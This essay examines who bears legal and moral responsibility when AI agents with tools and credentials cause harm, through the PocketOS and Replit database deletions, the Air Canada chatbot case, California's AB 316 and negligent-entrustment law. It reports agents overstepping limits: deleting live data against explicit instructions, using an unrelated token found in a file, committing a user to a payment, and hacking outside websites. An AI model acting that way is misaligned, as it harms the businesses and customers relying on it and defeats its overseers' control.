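# Human responsibility for harm done by AI systems that people have given tools and permissions

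## How people give AI systems the power to act

An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps and carries them out with tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. Companies and private users have agents write software, book travel, answer messages and run computer systems. Sometimes an agent deletes data, commits its user to a payment or gets into an account without being asked to. People must then decide whether the person who set the task, the company that built the agent, the owner of the system where the damage happened, or nobody should answer for the loss. Lawyers have mostly approached this question with rules that courts made for people, employers and products. Most philosophical theories of blame assume a human wrongdoer.

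If a language model that isn't connected to any other software writes "delete the database", nothing happens. The words take effect only if somebody has connected the model to a program that runs commands, and if a computer system accepts those commands as coming from someone authorized to give them.

### From text to action

Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that the chain of events is short when a user asks a chatbot to draft an email. The user types a request, the model produces a draft, and the user decides whether to send it. But when a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, the software may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and complete the purchase without further input from the user.

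People give a model the power to act through the software and permissions they put around it. Developers write tools, which are programs that the model can run by producing text in a fixed format. One tool searches the web, another edits a file, and another runs a command. Execution rights determine what those programs can do on the machine where they run. A command line on an engineer's laptop can usually do whatever the engineer can do there. Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) make other computer systems accept the agent's requests. Finally, software runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the task and the results so far, carries out the next step the model produces, and adds the result to the model's input. Talk Python, a programming podcast, describes coding agents as tools that read code, plan changes, run commands and edit files. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions.

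The loop changes when people make their choices. In Yao's account, the user gives an instruction at the start, and the agent breaks it into smaller goals. The agent then picks tools, runs them, evaluates the results and perhaps revises the goals, for as many steps as it takes. Unless the software pauses for human input, no one sees a later step before it happens.

Several parties help give an AI agent the power to act. The developer builds the model or the agent software. Often one company trains the model and another writes the tools and the agent loop. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work and connects it to real systems. The user gives it a particular task. The owner of the outside system, such as a bank or a hosting company, decides what kinds of credential to issue and what a valid request can do. The term "grantor" can cover anyone who gives an agent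 tools, credentials or permissions. The grantor is usually the deployer, but a user who pastes a password into a chat window is also one. These roles overlap in practice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the same small company as both the deployer and the party harmed in this section's main case.

### What an agent is told and what it can do

An instruction is what somebody has told the agent to do or not to do, while a permission is what the agent is technically able or allowed to do. People tend to treat the two as the same because, with a trustworthy employee, they nearly are. If a trustworthy bookkeeper has been told not to touch the savings account, it hardly matters that the bookkeeper knows the password.

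An AI agent can do harm when its access allows actions that its instructions forbid. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period in which a team has agreed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It still had access to the live database.

An instruction to a language model is only text in the model's input, so a good one can make a bad step less likely, possibly much less likely, but can't rule it out. Taking away a permission makes the step fail even when the model produces it. Instructions reduce expected loss by making mistakes less likely, and restricting permissions reduces it by limiting the harm a mistake can do. Suppose an agent produces a command to delete a database that it should have left alone. If it has no credential, the command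 fails. If its credential works only on a test system, the company loses some test data. If the credential opens the whole account, the same command deletes the company's business records. Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. The rule may also bear on what the law counts as reasonable care.

An agent can sometimes do more than the person who gave it permissions expects. Yao retells a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent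 could agree to the sponsorship without access to a bank account because it could send messages in his name.

Letting an agent read a file also lets it use any credential in that file, even if the person who granted access doesn't remember the credential is there or know what it opens. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News described running a coding agent in a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can reach, and then asking the agent to find its own secret key. The agent found the key in a couple of minutes, in a folder that the commenter had left open because the software seemed to need it.

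### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software lets rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 it lost its main database in nine seconds. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on the social network X that drew millions of views.

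Four companies were involved. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere with a built-in agent. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and Railway, a hosting company, stored the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News, described Cursor as Railway's product, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor. Both reports are wrong, and each treats two possible defendants as one. Railway's own account of the incident treats Cursor as one of several outside programs that can connect to Railway.

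The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers never see. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning the login details in use there did not match. Its next step was to delete a Railway volume, a unit of storage that holds an application's data. Crane had not asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a key, to delete a volume on Railway. It searched and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. Crane wrote that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when they created it.

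Railway disputes Crane's claim that its tokens carry no limits of any kind. In the company's published reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that customers can create tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it. Outside apps can also use a separate login method with finer permissions. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab conceded that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on The Daily WTF, a site about software gone wrong, reports a test of the process that partly supports both accounts. A token's reach depended on where in the product the customer created it, and even the narrowest token could do anything within its one environment. PocketOS could therefore have had a more limited token, but a project token for changing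 domains on the live service would still have been able to delete the live data.

The agent then sent Railway a single web request containing the token, the delete command and the ID of the volume that held the live (production) database. It is still a little unclear exactly how staging and production became confused. Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane for IBM in August, reported in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in both environments. The text the agent produced afterwards raises the possibility that both shared one volume ID. Either PocketOS had two volumes and the agent picked the wrong one, or a single volume served both environments, in which case a key confined to staging might not have helped.

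Railway's system checked the token and deleted the volume at once. If a person had deleted it through Railway's website, they would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The company knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's loss. An employee replied that this command is documented as deleting volumes immediately and permanently. The thread suggests that the hazard did not depend on an AI agent, although an agent may be more likely to run into it.

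The deletion also appeared to have removed the backups. Railway had warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and PocketOS's most recent copy elsewhere was three months old. Crane restored from that copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers stood at rental counters. But Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reproduced a post of 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and lost work, much less than reports written before the recovery suggest.

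### Rules, prompts and the missing confirmation

Crane's post put the most emphasis on the agent having been told not to do this. When he asked it why it had deleted the volume, it produced a statement quoting one instruction never to guess and another never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Crane traced these to Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume over the web is not a git command, so the second rule did not literally cover the deletion, though any engineer would have understood its purpose.

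Crane called the statement a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and The Daily WTF argued that a language model cannot confess to anything. The statement is decent evidence that the rules were in the model's input, but it doesn't reliably show why the model produced the delete command, because the model wrote the statement afterwards, in answer to a question that invited an apology.

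It is also uncertain how freely the agent could act. Crane's post described it as acting "entirely on its own initiative". In a later message, which a commenter quoted on Hacker News, he wrote that it "wasn't autonomous" and was running in Cursor's Plan Mode. Crane understood that mode to be read-only until a person approves the plan, and he cited a Cursor employee who had admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. Cursor's *CLI Agent Modes and Cloud Handoff*, a product announcement, presents Plan Mode as a way to design an approach before coding, and uses the phrase "without making changes" only for a different setting, Ask Mode. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed no answer from either.

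The Daily WTF suspected that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval prompts for outside tools. That inference seems weak, because the agent did not use Railway's connection for AI tools. It sent an ordinary web request from the command line, and Crane does not give his approval settings for such requests. He told Aquino that he was watching the screen as it happened, but the agent acted too fast for watching to help much.

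Crane's main demand was for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The Daily WTF was sceptical, since most cloud companies don't ask for confirmation when a request has a valid key. Several people on Hacker News added that an agent asked "are you sure?" would answer yes. They are probably right about a question put to the agent, which would handle it as one more step in its loop. But a message to a person, or a delay before the deletion takes effect, stops the agent from making a deletion final by itself. Railway chose the delay. A customer writing as sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would change anything, and was told that deletions now had a two-day grace period. Another user in the thread still wanted keys with narrower permissions.

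### The human decisions behind nine seconds

The table sets out the choices that made the deletion possible, or made it worse. It leaves open whether any of them was careless.

| Who | Decision | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supplied Claude Opus 4.6 for use in other companies' agents | The model produced the delete command |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | Connected the model to a command line and relied at least partly on written rules | The command reached Railway |
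| Railway | Let deletions by web request run at once | Nobody had time to undo it |
| Railway | Made backups disappear along with their volume | PocketOS could not restore recent data itself |
| Railway | Offered no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, and gave little guidance on reach | A key for web domains could delete data |
| PocketOS | Ran the agent where it could search files and send web requests | The agent could look for a key and use it |
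| PocketOS | Created a token for the whole account | The key worked on production |
| PocketOS | Stored the token in a readable file | The agent found it |
| PocketOS | Gave staging and production volumes the same name | A mix-up became easier |
| PocketOS | Kept no recent backup outside Railway | The outage lasted the weekend |

If either the stored token or the instant deletion had been absent, the same faulty step would have done PocketOS little or no harm. The decisions in the other nine rows would also have done no harm that Friday without the faulty step. The rental businesses made none of these decisions, but they had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

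### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about cases like this go wrong quickly, because people use "responsible" for at least four things.

Being responsible for harm can mean having caused it. In that sense, the agent, the token and everyone in the table were responsible. But harm can have many causes, and some aren't people, as when a storm causes a flood. Finding a cause therefore does little to establish who should be held accountable.

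Responsibility can mean moral blame. Blaming people means judging that they acted badly, that they could have done otherwise, and that they either knew what they were doing or failed to find out what they should have known. An engineer who stores an access key without asking what it gives access to may deserve some blame, while one who stores the same key after the supplier misled them about it may deserve much less.

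Legal liability depends on statutes, contracts or earlier court decisions. People can be liable without having done anything blameworthy, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake, and someone who behaved badly may not be liable if they owed the victim no legal duty.

Another kind of responsibility is having to explain what happened, which people often call accountability. PocketOS owed its customers an explanation of where their bookings had gone even if its suppliers were entirely at fault, and Railway published an explanation and changed its product without a court order. Aquino quotes Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, as saying that only a human can be accountable for what an AI system produces. Her view leaves open which human that is. James Cook, also of IBM, gave Aquino the example of an agent that advises an employee on parental leave, works out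 what the employee is owed and files the request. If the agent makes a mistake, HR, IT, the compliance office and the manager of the process could each assume that one of the others will explain it.

The two main kinds of legal liability are civil and criminal. Someone who is civilly liable must compensate whoever suffered the harm, who normally has to sue and show that the claim is more likely true than not. Someone who is criminally liable can be punished by the state, which must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, prove a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness.

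Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Neither he nor Railway has suggested that anyone meant to destroy the data, so any legal dispute is more likely to be civil, either between PocketOS and its suppliers or between PocketOS and the rental firms that spent a Saturday without their records.

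## The defence that the AI acted on its own

Suppose one of the rental firms sued PocketOS for its lost Saturday. PocketOS could answer that nobody there had asked the agent to delete anything, and that the agent had done it by itself. Anysphere and Anthropic could give much the same answer if PocketOS sued them. This argument, the autonomy defence, runs as follows:

1. The AI agent chose the harmful act.
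2. No person told it to.
3. A free choice by someone else breaks the chain of responsibility between the defendant's earlier conduct and the harm.
4. So the defendant is not liable.

In some incidents an AI agent really has done something that nobody asked for. And when everyone involved is human, courts often relieve one person of liability because another person later chose to do harm. If a shop sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer, who stabs a neighbour with it a month later, the neighbour can sue the customer but would probably lose a case against the shop. The sale was one cause of the injury, but the customer's later decision to stab the neighbour was what lawyers call an intervening act.

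### Why someone else's choice can end liability

The customer's decision moves liability from the shop to the customer, whom the neighbour can sue and the state can prosecute. If an AI agent takes the customer's place, liability can't move to it, because software is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An agent owns nothing and a court can't order it to pay, so a court that accepted the defence would leave the rental firm with a loss and nobody to sue.

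The defence also uses "chose" in two senses. Cursor's agent chose to delete the volume in the sense that the model produced a delete command when it could have produced something else, and no human picked that command. The rule about intervening acts requires choice in a stronger sense, by someone who understands what they are doing and whom others can fairly expect to hold back. Some people think that advanced models understand what they are doing, or soon will, but even if they are right, accepting the defence would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

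A person whose carelessness made a harm possible can be responsible for it even when someone else freely chose to cause it. If a hotel leaves its room keys on an unattended desk and a thief uses one to rob a guest, a court may well hold the hotel liable too, because theft is what the hotel should have guarded against. Companies restrict an agent's access partly because it may produce a bad command. If a deployer carelessly ignored that danger, the bad command would be a poor excuse even if the agent were a person.

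A legislature could make software a legal person. Companies already have that status, so not being human doesn't rule an agent out. An agent with its own fund or insurance policy could pay victims without a long dispute over which human was at fault. But the legal scholar Michael Duffy urged caution in a 2023 article. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis of a California bill on the autonomy defence, quotes his warning that the people and companies that profited from developing AI might avoid liability for the harm it does. Somebody would have to put money into the agent's fund, and a developer whose losses were limited to that sum would have a reason to keep it small.

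### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada attempted this defence in a widely reported case about a chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022 while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada employees later explained that the airline did not allow this.

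Moffatt claimed a refund. Air Canada replied that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer, which led to the correct policy. It also denied responsibility for the answer itself. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* quotes the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, on that denial: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". A BBC article reproduced in the California analysis attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the words "in effect" suggest that Rivers was summarising the airline's position, and Air Canada may never have stated it so directly.

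Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Sookman (2024) explains in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone wrong information that they then rely on to their detriment. The airline lost because it had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not simply because it owned the chatbot. Rivers also found that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. About C$650 of that was damages, according to the legal magazine Business Law Today, and the rest was interest and fees.

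The decision carries limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Steve Hedley of University College Cork called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, in an email thread among academic lawyers that includes Daly's (2024) contribution, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Sookman treats it as a small step from older law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. Mondaq notes that the airline made little effort to explain its chatbot. The case therefore gives a fair idea of how an adjudicator will react when a company offers little beyond the defence that its AI acted on its own. It is much weaker evidence about a company that tested its system thoroughly and can produce the results, or about an agent that can delete files and spend money.

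### What California's law rules out

California's legislature removed the autonomy defence with AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The section is only a few sentences long, and the main difficulty is understanding how its parts fit together.

The definition of artificial intelligence in subdivision (a) covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, but a system must be able to infer from its input how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. An agent built on a language model easily meets this definition, while a script that deletes old files every night probably doesn't, because it follows fixed steps without inferring anything.

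The ban in subdivision (b) applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, with no exception for small firms or private individuals. In a case like the PocketOS deletion, it would cover Anthropic as developer of the model, Anysphere as developer of the agent and PocketOS as the agent's user. It might not cover Railway, which accepted the delete request but neither built nor ran the agent. But Railway would have little use for the autonomy defence, because a claim against it would concern its own tokens, its backups and the lack of a delay before deletion.

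Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The subdivision says both that this argument "shall not be a defense" and that the defendant "may not assert" it. The first phrase means the argument would fail even if all its factual claims were true. The second appears to stop a lawyer from making the argument to a jury at all. Since the section is in the Civil Code and deals with harm to a plaintiff, it seems to be meant for civil lawsuits and not for prosecutions.

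Subdivision (c) sets out what a defendant may still argue. Defendants keep any other affirmative defence, which is an argument that they should not be liable even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. They may bring evidence about causation and about foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of the kind that happened. This is slightly odd drafting, because a plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to prove both anyway. Defendants may also bring evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", so that a court can divide liability by each party's share of the fault. An AI agent is presumably neither a person nor an entity in this sense, so a jury could assign part of the fault to Anysphere or Railway but none to the software.

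Most of subdivision (c) addresses an objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce. They accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify the point. Judges may still find it hard to separate permitted evidence from the forbidden argument. For example, a developer may show the jury that its model never produced a delete command in ten thousand tests of similar tasks, because that is evidence about foreseeability. But the developer's lawyer may not use the same evidence to argue that the model, and not the developer, caused the harm.

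### Losing the defence and winning the case

In a hypothetical case, a landlord in California has an AI agent run the heating in an apartment block. The manufacturer of the heating controls has supplied a login and states in its manual that the login works only for that block. Because of a fault in the manufacturer's system, the login also works for the greenhouse next door. On a cold night the agent turns off the greenhouse's heating, and the grower's plants die. The grower sues the landlord.

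The landlord is not allowed to argue that the agent did this on its own, but may show the jury the manual and point out that nobody had reported the fault and that the agent had run the heating for a year without trouble. If the jury decided that the landlord took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm, the landlord would owe nothing, and the grower could turn to the company that made the controls.

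Now suppose the company had written to the landlord a month earlier, warning that the login also gave access to other buildings' controls, and the landlord had ignored the letter. The landlord would probably lose. The results differ because of what the landlord knew and did, not because of the agent's autonomy, which was the same in both versions.

If that is how most cases would go anyway, the statute may change little. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis found no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, and described the bill as ruling it out in advance. The Senate Appropriations Committee, however, thought the bill might make plaintiffs more likely to win and lead more of them to sue. Both committees could be right, because an argument that has never won can still make a lawsuit slower and more expensive, and a plaintiff with a small claim may then give up. One of the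 bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, said it did not want to wait decades while companies tried out new legal theories of this kind.

AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so the grower still has to rely on California's general rule that people are liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

### Ferguson and the audit trails

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has disputed the factual claim that nobody told the agent to do it. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Bolt (2026) quotes the answer at length in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*. Ferguson promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", which means describing them as if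 they were people with wills of their own. In many cases, Ferguson said, AI companies had announced that their systems had escaped their control, but the audit trails, which log the instructions a system received and the steps it took, then showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". Ferguson concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

A later Reuters report, published by BNN Bloomberg as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), summarised Ferguson's remarks more narrowly. In that version, he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for the harm if the tests result in hacks.

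There is good evidence that agents do not always do as people tell them. The Replit and PocketOS agents both broke their instructions and deleted databases that nobody wanted to delete, so these cases count as evidence even though a company might have a motive to exaggerate how independent its agent was. AsiaOne's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that AI companies had themselves disclosed cases of agents going beyond human instructions, getting onto the internet and hacking outside websites.

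Ferguson spoke of many cases, not all, so a few counterexamples don't refute the claim. Some of the disagreement may come from what people count as an instruction. In a hacking test, somebody tells the agent to break into a computer. If the agent is supposed to attack a practice machine and attacks a stranger's instead, the log will show an order to hack and an attack on a target that nobody assigned. Ferguson could read that log as proof that the agent did what it was told, and the company could draw the opposite conclusion. Ferguson's quoted remarks don't identify a particular log, so it is hard to know how many incidents fit the description.

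Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that the PocketOS case complicates Ferguson's view, because the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. This seems right, but it also supports much of Ferguson's view, because people gave the agent its power to act, whether or not they told it to use that power in this way. Brinsa calls autonomy "itself an engineered condition" because someone picked the model, connected it to tools, issued the credentials and decided when it needed approval. However, PocketOS did not know how much access its token gave, which matters a good deal when deciding whether the company was careless.

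Comparing an AI agent to a hammer works best where the user wants the result. A hammer moves only when somebody swings it, so the person holding it has chosen the blow. Crane set a routine task and didn't choose the deletion that the agent carried out. Nobody should expect a court to hold an agent liable, any more than they would blame a hammer. But the comparison doesn't help a court choose among the company that made the agent, the company that connected it and the person who set the task.

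Ferguson's record also suggests a more limited position than the remarks in Austin might imply. In September 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. By Brinsa's account, Ferguson held that the provider of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses does wrong only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. A developer could quote Ferguson's dissent in its defence if a customer's agent caused harm that the developer had no reason to expect.

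The remarks indicate how the agency may use its existing powers, but they are not law. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and planned to demand information from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan concludes in an October 2026 column, *A view from DC*, that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Such logs could expose carelessness, but they could equally help a company show that it was careful. The landlord, for example, would want a record showing that the agent had used only the login in the manual.

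Even if everyone agreed that AI agents are tools, a victim would still need a law that covers the harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, while experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds that it may be unclear how existing law applies when an agent hacks someone. This is partly because hacking laws often require intent, which is hard to prove when no human wanted the break-in.

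### What blaming the machine can do

Blaming the machine can be accurate when the aim is to explain a failure. In the PocketOS incident, the model did produce a delete command after a login failed. Knowing this is useful because Anthropic could train the model on similar situations, Anysphere could require a person to approve delete commands, and PocketOS could store its tokens where an agent can't read them. Engineers who investigate a plane crash may likewise blame a cracked bolt. They then find out who made and inspected the bolt, because those people can improve how bolts are made and checked.

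Compensation has to come from someone with money, and even if an insurer pays for an agent's mistakes, a human or a company has paid the premiums. Victims also want someone to answer for what happened and commit to change. An agent can produce text that looks like such an answer, as the PocketOS agent did, but that text doesn't commit anyone to act differently.

A legal penalty deters people because they know about it in advance and take care to avoid losing money or liberty. An AI agent has neither to lose. Developers do train models with what they call reward and penalty, but that kind of penalty adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it produces some outputs less often. A developer can also put a warning about fines into the model's input, which may change the output, but the warning has the same weakness as any other instruction to a model. A fine affects what agents do only if it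 falls on people or companies that can retrain them, restrict them or switch them off.

Penalties on people also have limits. A landlord who had taken every reasonable precaution would learn little from paying for the greenhouse, except perhaps to buy more insurance or to stop using agents. There may still be a case for making the landlord pay, since the grower was even less able to prevent the loss, but that case does not depend on the landlord having done wrong.

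## Handing a dangerous tool to someone unfit to use it

Someone harmed by an AI agent can look for wrongdoing in a person's decision to give the agent its login, and not only in what the agent did afterward. Courts have long held people liable for handing a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, which American lawyers call negligent entrustment. The idea fits AI agents less well than it first appears to.

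### The loaded gun

In *Dixon v Bell*, an English case of 1816, Dixon and Bell both lodged in the house of a man named Leman. After several robberies in the neighbourhood, Bell kept a gun there loaded with printing type. While he was away, he sent his servant, a girl of about thirteen or fourteen, to fetch it. He asked Leman to first take out the priming, the small amount of powder that sets off the main charge. Leman did so, told the girl he had, and gave her the gun. She later pointed it in play at Dixon's eight-year-old son and pulled the trigger. The boy lost his right eye and two teeth, and a jury awarded his father £100.

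Bell's lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that Bell had taken every precaution anyone could expect of him. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, accepted that Bell had meant to prevent harm and called it "a hard case". But Bell had made the gun dangerous by loading it, he said, so Bell had to make it safe again by firing it or drawing out the charge. Mr Justice Bayley added that some grains of powder might remain after Leman removed the priming.

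Dixon had sued on two grounds: that Bell knew the girl was too young to have the gun, and that he took too little care of a gun he knew was loaded. Both judges focused on the gun and barely mentioned the girl, though lawyers now describe the case as one about an unfit servant. On the judges' reasoning, Bell might have lost even if he had sent an adult. Removing the priming made a shot less likely, much as a written rule makes a bad command from an AI agent less likely. Removing the charge would have been more like taking away the agent's credential.

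In 1932 Lord Macmillan, a judge in the House of Lords, cited the case as an example of the care the law demands from people who give out loaded firearms, which he described as "amounting in effect to insurance against risk". If courts treated an administrator's password like a loaded gun, whoever gave it to an agent would nearly always have to pay for the harm the agent did with it. Modern American law is less strict with suppliers.

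### What a victim has to prove

American courts usually start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many state courts have adopted parts of it, though it is not a statute. Under section 308, people are negligent if they let someone else use a thing they control, or take part in an activity they control, when they know or should know that this person is likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm to others.

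Section 390 is a special case of that rule. It applies to anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable piece of property, for another person to use. The supplier is liable for the resulting physical harm if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the other person was likely to use the chattel in an unreasonably dangerous way because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise". Viorst (2018), in *Negligent Entrustment of Guns and Other Dangerous Instrumentalities*, breaks a claim under section 390 into five elements:

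1. The defendant entrusted a chattel to someone.
2. That person was unfit to use it.
3. The defendant knew of the unfitness or had reason to know.
4. The entrustment was a proximate cause of the injury, which requires that the injury was foreseeable.
5. The plaintiff suffered damage of the kind that the rule covers.

Courts disagree about who counts as having entrusted something. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), Luella Wilson gave her grandnephew the money for a car and a dealer sold it to him. He had an accident that seriously injured his passenger, Mark Vince. The defendants argued that only an owner, or someone with a right to control the car, can entrust it. Courts in some other states had accepted this argument, but the Vermont Supreme Court rejected it because a car is just as dangerous in an incompetent driver's hands when the driver owns it. The court revived the claims against the dealer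 and its president, and agreed that a jury should decide the claim against Wilson. Colorado's courts are stricter and, according to Viorst, do not treat lending someone money for a car as entrustment, though a gift of money may qualify.

People can be unfit to use a dangerous thing for reasons other than youth or drunkenness. The Restatement's official commentary, which the Kansas Supreme Court quoted in *Martell v. Driscoll* (2013), counts people as unfit if they lack the necessary training, belong to a "notoriously incompetent" class, or have behaved dangerously before. Someone who could use the thing safely is also unfit if that person has "a propensity or fixed purpose to misuse it". In one of the Restatement's examples, a customer rents a car after announcing that he will drive from Boston to New York in three hours to win a bet, which makes him unfit even if he is an excellent driver.

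The third element protects most suppliers. Section 390 uses the phrase "reason to know", so a court looks only at the facts the supplier already had and what they implied. The supplier does not have to make reasonable enquiries, as it would under the phrase "should know" in section 308. Viorst reports that courts applying Colorado law have generally used section 390.

In *Mele v. Turner*, a 1986 Washington case, an 18-year-old university student was mowing his neighbours' lawn with their rotary mower. For more than an hour he swept away grass clippings by hand with the engine running, until the blade hit four of his fingers. One of the owners had come home while he was mowing, checked that he knew which areas to cut, and gone indoors. Justice Andersen found no evidence that the owners had reason to expect the student to use the mower dangerously. They had no duty to question the competence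 of a college student with no obvious impairment, or to warn him of a danger he already knew about.

On the fourth element, suppliers can be liable even for another person's deliberate crime if it was foreseeable. Viorst describes private gun sellers who knew their buyers were minors and showed them how to saw off a shotgun's barrel. A federal court held that the sellers' conduct could be a proximate cause of the shootings that followed. A petrol station sold a cup of petrol to a buyer who threw it over someone and set it alight. A Colorado court found the station not liable because it thought the attack was not reasonably foreseeable.

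### Who hands what to whom

People can compare an AI agent with Bell's servant or with his gun, and each comparison leads to a different defendant. If the agent is like the servant, it is the unfit user and its credential is the gun. If the agent is like the gun, the unfit user is a person who receives it from an employer or vendor without knowing how to handle it.

| Element | The agent as unfit user | The agent as dangerous tool |
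|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Whoever grants the access, usually the deployer | The employer or vendor that provides the agent |
| Thing supplied | A credential, tool or permission | The agent and whatever access comes with it |
| Recipient | The AI agent | An employee or customer |
| Unfitness | A tendency to exceed instructions or take reckless steps | Lack of training, or a plan to misuse the agent |
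| Knowledge | The deployer knew of the tendency or had reason to know | The employer or vendor knew of the lack of training or the plan, or had reason to know |
| Cause | The agent foreseeably did harm with that access | The person foreseeably did harm with the agent |
| Damage | Physical harm, under section 390 | Physical harm, under section 390 |

If the agent in the PocketOS deletion is treated as the unfit user, PocketOS is the supplier, and the rental firms could sue it for leaving the agent with a powerful token. If the agent is treated as the tool, Anysphere is the supplier and PocketOS is the recipient, so the rental firms would have to show that Anysphere had reason to think PocketOS unfit to run a coding agent.

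### The agent as the unfit user

The wording of Section 308 does not fit an AI agent, because the rule concerns letting "a third person" use something, and an agent is not a person in law. Since an agent "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, the law has to place the duty on someone else, such as the deployer.

The difficulty is greater where the victim must prove that the recipient also committed a wrong. Colorado requires this, according to Viorst, and software can't commit a legal wrong. But Alabama's Supreme Court dropped a similar requirement in *Keller v. Kiedinger* (1980). An 18-year-old had let 14-year-old Denise Keller drive his aunt's car. She crossed into the wrong lane, swerved to avoid an oncoming car and drowned when the car overturned into a pond. Chief Justice Torbert held that the recipient's incompetence must cause the injury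 but that the recipient need not have been negligent. Some people are too incompetent to be legally negligent, but lending them a car is still dangerous.

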